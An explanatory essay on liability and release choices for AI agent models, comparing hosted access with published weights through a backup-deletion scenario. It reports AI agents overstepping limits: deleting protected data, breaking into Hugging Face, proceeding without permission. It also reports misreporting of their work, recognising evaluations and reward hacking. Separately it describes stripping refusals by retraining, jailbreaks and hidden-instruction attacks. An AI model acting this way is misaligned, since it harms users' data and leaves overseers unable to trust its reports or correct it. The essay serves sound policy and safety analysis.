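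The developer is often the most visible party with money, though it had no part in running the agent. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim could argue that the developer should have foreseen the harm when it published the weights, for instance because its tests had shown the model deleting data it was told to leave alone. The developer would answer that somebody else removed the safeguards and that this broke the chain of causation. That answer is weaker if the developer knew the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon. Courts have not yet settled how far a developer's duty of care extends in such cases.

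Publishing a model's weights also doesn't end all of the developer's duties. Courts in many American states require manufacturers that learn of a serious danger after a sale to warn buyers where they reasonably can. If courts extend this duty to published weights, a developer would have to announce a newly found flaw, correct the documentation and ask the sites that host the files to pass on the warning. The developer can't recall the copies, so it should do more of the safety work before release.

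The European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer.

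Parts of the directive favour the developer of an open model. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist's release probably qualifies, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not. The directive also treats bare source code as information, not as a product, and it is unclear whether a file of weights would be treated the same way. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use it professionally. The company could not use it to claim for its own lost backups, though its customers in Europe could claim for their family photographs.

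### The same photographs, lost in two ways

Suppose that recovering the photographs from old disks costs $500 per customer, or $200,000 in all, that the customers sue in California, and that their contracts don't limit what they can claim.

In the hosted version, the company uses the developer's own product. The developer promises that it will hold every deletion for approval, but a flaw lets this one through. The log shows the request, the missing approval prompt and the permissions that the IT department had set too broadly. In the download version, a stranger has retrained the published model to stop asking questions and posted the result online. The IT department downloads the retrained model and runs it in a harness with no approval step. The developer's tests had shown the original model making risky deletions, but the developer published the weights without mentioning this. A jury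 might divide the fault as follows, though the percentages are invented.

| Party | Hosted service | Modified download |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 60% ($120,000) | 50% ($100,000) |
| The developer | 40% ($80,000) | 10% ($20,000) |
| The stranger | Not involved | 40% ($80,000) |

The model requests the same deletion in both versions, so the answers to whose goal it served and who chose the steps can be the same. In the hosted version, both parties can pay, and the developer can fix the flaw for every other customer the next day. In the download version, nobody can find the stranger. California generally lets a victim collect an entire economic loss from any party at fault, so the customers can still get their $200,000 from the company. But the parties who can be found have to cover the stranger's $80,000 share, and other copies of the modified model stay in use.

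The customers are in a much worse position if no company deployed the agent. Suppose an unknown person runs the modified model from home, and it breaks into the company's servers and deletes the same photographs. Unless the company's security was careless, the customers can sue only the developer, even though somebody else altered and ran the model. The developer's defence would depend heavily on what it had tested before release, what it knew about how easily others could remove the safeguards, and what it had told the people who downloaded the weights.

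## Choosing how to release a model under each reading

Suppose the developer of the model behind the manager's agent has finished a better version. The developer could keep it for internal staff, share it with a few partners, host it for any paying customer, widen access in stages, or publish the weights. The table shows what the developer could still do after each choice.

| Option | Monitor | Correct | Withdraw |
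|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Every run, if somebody reads the logs | Change the model, harness or permissions | Stop all runs |
| Limited partners | Requests to its servers, and whatever partners agree to report | Give the partners a new version | End the partners' access |
| Hosted access | Requests to its servers, but not everything a customer's harness does with the answers | Update the model or its filters for all customers | Cut off one customer or all of them |
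| Staged release | The same as for hosted access, with fewer users to watch at first | Fix a fault before admitting the next group | Halt or reverse the expansion, unless the last stage was open weights |
| Open weights | Only what users report | Publish a new version, which users can ignore | Not possible |

A developer needs a system that can watch a model's tasks and stop them even if it uses the model only internally, which looks like the safest option. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI built such a system, called Control Room, before it widened its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship it launched in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

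A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it. In June 2026, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then put Fable and a related model, Mythos, under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the rule was so complex to comply with that Anthropic pulled both products entirely, even for customers who had done nothing wrong.

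Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, doubts that the power to revoke access does much good. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that this power comes from a contract and covers only a laboratory's own customers, whereas the attackers people worry about were never customers. This is a good objection if the danger is a criminal with a downloaded model. It is much weaker if the danger is an agent that deletes its own user's backups, because the manager's company is a customer and the laboratory can revoke its access.

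A staged release lets a developer gather evidence before widening access. OpenAI used one for GPT-6 Astra in September, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, but it finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Each developer therefore has to set its own standard, and the two readings suggest different tests.

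### If the agent is an instrument

On the instrument reading, a developer deciding how to release a model mostly considers who would misuse it and how much more harm they could do with it than with models they can already get. This added harm is the *marginal* risk. If 1,000 criminals would use the new model and 950 of them could do the same damage with an older one, the release adds only the damage done by the other 50. After release, the law regulates what people do with the model, and deployers choose the harness and permissions because they know what an agent could break in their own systems.

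Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest defence of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, not development, and that governments can and must regulate highly consequential uses as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, regardless of whose program caused the fall or what its goal was.

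They also give a reason to expect developers' own tests to miss problems. The medical software company Epic sold a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so some of the cases it seemed to predict in validation were ones a doctor had already caught.

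Regulating uses works best where a regulator already exists, and nobody licenses agents that cut cloud bills. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for highly consequential tasks, but an agent with broad credentials can quickly turn a routine office job into a consequential one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that adoption will be slow, and argues that controlling advanced systems is not enough unless they are also aligned, meaning that their aims match what people want.

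Another argument against holding models back under the instrument reading is that the delay achieves so little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and favors working on resilience instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's July estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was released on November 17, so if that gap held, open models would match its cyber skills between about March and June 2027.

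A few months can still be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The manager's company might adapt by setting its cloud account to keep deleted files for a week, which would protect it against agents from every developer.

### What the July letter means by control

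The best-known recent statement in favour of open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it. Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

The letter argues that open weights give customers "greater control", by which it means that they can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like and avoid being locked into one supplier. It doesn't discuss how much agents do unaided or argue that they are tools. A company could have all this control and still have very little over what its agent does. If the IT department runs a downloaded model on the company's own servers, no supplier can withdraw it or see the customers'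 photographs, but the manager would still not find out until morning which backups the agent had deleted.

The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine. The break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month gives the argument about defenders some support. According to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough.

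The argument about inspection relies on a comparison with open-source software that holds only in part. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, describes how outside experts constantly read the code of Signal, the messaging service she heads, and report problems that her team can patch. She thinks being able to examine an open model is useful, but denies that the virtues of open-source software carry over cleanly to AI. Programmers can't trace the deletion of backups to a line in a file of weights, as they could trace a fault in Signal's code. But outsiders can run a model a thousand times in a harness that its developer never tried, and publish the results.

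### If control can pass to the agent

Misuse tests cover users with bad aims. On the control-shift reading, developers should also consider users with ordinary aims, whose agents may do things the users would have forbidden. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. A developer who does release a capable model should, on this reading, first test whether it stays within its scope over long tasks.

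If the developer might publish the weights, it has to repeat those tests on modified copies, including those modified for legitimate purposes. For example, a bookkeeping firm might retrain the model to finish more of its accounts by rewarding it for every finished job. Because questions delay a job, the firm could unintentionally teach the model to stop asking them.

In a statement of Anthropic's position published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei calls for tests before release but doesn't go into this detail. He writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment tests would presumably include whether a model keeps to its assignment. Less capable models, such as those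 from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants to restrict sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on companies that copy models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He doesn't claim to know that open models are more dangerous overall, and thinks testing should settle the question.

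Both sides have money at stake. Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's sales, and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many in the industry are sincere about their safety views, but that closed laboratories are commercially vulnerable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), notes that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It supports exempting smaller developers, but would not let AI laboratories set the thresholds alone.

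### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

OpenAI gave an example of testing modified weights when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that tests of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by taking the role of an attacker who had considerable expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

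The researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and on 264 hacking challenges for cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability on its own scale of dangers.

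On the four internal biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the malicious training. The hacking practice made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

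Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated the worst case, since their training sets were small and their harnesses simple.

They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, each could truthfully report that it had added very little, even though the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one available at the start.

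The study measured dangerous knowledge and skill, but not whether gpt-oss keeps to an assignment, so it is much more informative under the instrument reading than under the control-shift reading. It does offer some evidence about long tasks, because when gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was often because it managed its time badly, struggled with external functions or gave up too soon. The model was safe partly because of these weaknesses, which developers work hard to remove.

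The results also became outdated quickly. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues put the cyber capabilities of every model they had evaluated clearly below High. Infobae reports that by November 2026, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical, the level above High. A developer can still reuse the method by retraining a copy of its model to finish jobs regardless of the consequences, then repeating the cloud-bill test in which the backups are off limits.

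### Autonomy in European law

The European Union treats autonomy as a possible reason for closer scrutiny of a model. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing them against attack and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can designate such models individually using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Recital 111, these criteria include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", where "tools" means external functions. The Commission adds in its guidance on agents that such factors can be decisive.

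Designation does not forbid publishing the weights, so autonomy isn't a reason to keep a model closed under the Act. The autonomy criterion is also hard to apply, because Feng and colleagues' levels depend on the harness as well as the model. A regulator would have to judge the model in the strongest harness available to outsiders, not just in the developer's own product.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

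OpenAI took scope seriously in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Its earlier tests had seemed to show progress on scope. In one internal benchmark for computer use, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's, according to Tom's Hardware. But GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, did worse on scope than its predecessor.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It could continue without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less prone to stopping before a job was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Both may well come from the same change, since a model trained to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.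 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the right balance was difficult to find. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

A developer who held strictly to the instrument reading could have released the model and told customers to tighten their permissions. OpenAI instead held it back and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. By then, the company had also briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

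The replacement's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which makes it harder for a user to correct the agent. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Good test results are therefore less reassuring, since a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

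OpenAI hosts GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could tighten the default limits on risky cyber requests in response to its findings. Infobae notes that this also hinders some legitimate security research. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone, including security researchers, could have removed the limits.

### Why neither label settles the release

People routinely withhold dangerous tools, so the fact that a model is only a tool is not a good reason to release it. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. A program that exploits such a flaw has no goals and chooses no subgoals, yet responsible researchers tell the software's maker and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish the program. A tool's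 usefulness to criminals is a reason to withhold it, and a perfectly obedient tool may be more useful to them than one that sometimes refuses.

Arguing that a model should stay closed because it is more than a tool isn't much better. The best-documented breaches, at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests on the live internet, involved agents running on closed models. Keeping the weights private stopped strangers from copying those models, but it did not confine the agents to their tests.

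This doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous. The breaches are well documented partly because the laboratories had logs and let investigators read them. If an anonymous person's downloaded agent had broken into Hugging Face, perhaps nobody would have learned which model it used. Closed laboratories can also admit outside inspectors without publishing anything, as OpenAI did after the break-in. The laboratory then controls who gets in and for how long, whereas critics can examine open weights without permission.

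Independent tests suggest that a model's openness is only a rough guide to how it behaves. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open models were generally more vulnerable.

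The pattern was less clear for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 50.9% and 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test had only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on hidden instructions.

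### An estimate for one model

A rough calculation helps to find where the two readings disagree. Suppose people run 100,000 copies of a model, and each copy does 200 long tasks a year. Suppose also that the model commits one serious act outside its scope in every 10 million tasks. All three numbers are invented. The expected number of serious acts in a year is

100,000 × 200 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 2

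Over three years, the expected total is 6 serious acts if nobody updates any copy. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the fault completely after the first year, the expected total is 2, so on these assumptions hosting prevents 4 serious acts.

People on each side could accept the multiplication and reject the numbers that go into it.

| Input | Objection from the instrument reading | Objection from the control-shift reading |
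|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies | Most of these users would otherwise run a similar model | Nobody can count or limit copies of published weights |
| One serious act in 10 million tasks | Deployers can lower the rate with better permissions | Modified copies may have a much higher rate |
| No downloaded copy is updated | Many deployers will install a corrected version | The most dangerous copies are the least likely to change |
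| The hosted model is fixed after a year | Outsiders with the weights might have found the fault sooner | Monitoring might reveal the fault within weeks |

The objection about similar models can nearly eliminate the difference. If 90% of the users would otherwise run another open model with the same fault rate, 5.4 of the 6 serious acts would happen anyway, and publication would add only 0.6. But the developer has to show that the other model has the same rate. Tests of marginal misuse risk don't measure this rate, because a model can match another's knowledge of biology and still be far more likely to overstep on a long task.

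The modified copies in the objection can enlarge the difference just as much. If users retrain 5% of the copies in a way that makes a serious act 100 times as likely, those 5,000 copies will produce 10 expected acts over their million tasks a year, while the other 95,000 produce 1.9. The expected yearly total rises from 2 to 11.9.

The gap between hosted and downloaded models is smaller if some downloaded copies are also fixed, or if the hosted fix is incomplete. If 60% of downloaded copies get a complete fix after the first year, their three-year total falls from 6 to 3.6. The hosted total of 2 is optimistic, because a new version can be worse at staying within scope than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. If the hosted fix removes only half of the fault, the hosted total is 4.

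No test before release can establish that serious acts occur as rarely as once in 10 million tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a developer would need about 30 million tasks without a serious act, which is a year and a half of work for all 100,000 copies. A small trial wouldn't help much, because 10,000 copies running for six months would do only a million tasks and, at a rate of one in 10 million, would have a 90% chance of committing no serious act. A developer therefore has to count milder signs that occur more often, such as forbidden requests that the harness blocks. It can count far more of these with hosted access than with open weights.

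As a compromise, a developer who wants to publish eventually could host the model first, collect the near misses, change the weights to fix the problems they reveal, and then publish the weights. But an open model released a year late may attract few users if its competitors are only months behind, and companies miss out on the savings from using it in the meantime. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews.

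### What to do with each test result

The table gives the step that each reading recommends for a particular result. "Modified" means that testers retrained the weights as an outsider might.

| What the developer finds | Instrument reading | Control-shift reading | Same step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as built or modified, adds serious cyber or biological danger to what is already available | Withhold the weights and restrict access | Withhold the weights and restrict access | **Yes** |
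| It adds little danger and stays within scope on long tasks, even when modified | Publish the weights if there is reason to | Publish the weights if there is reason to | **Yes** |
| It adds little danger but often leaves its scope as built | Publish, with a warning about permissions | Hold it back until fixed, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| It stays within scope as built but not after cheap retraining | Publish, and hold whoever retrains it responsible | Host it, unless similar open models are just as easy to spoil | No |
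| Nobody has tested it on long tasks | Publish if the misuse risk is low | Test it, then host it in stages | No |
| Staff already use it internally | Seal off the test environment, and watch and stop runs | Seal off the test environment, and watch and stop runs | **Yes** |
| The developer decides on any outside release | Publish the test results and let outsiders check them | Publish the test results and let outsiders check them | **Yes** |

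Some supporters of open models already back the agreement about outside checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and others released Model Risk Bench, a free set of shared risk definitions, tests and training methods, in December 2026. Published test results would help deployers choose a model and would also matter in court if an agent later did harm.

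All three disagreements concern a model that gives criminals little they don't already have but can't be relied on to keep to its assignment. For such a model, the instrument reading depends on deployers to set good permissions. Some will, and a developer could test how many before releasing the model by giving it to fifty ordinary IT departments, with copies of their own cloud accounts, and counting how many leave the agent able to delete the backups.
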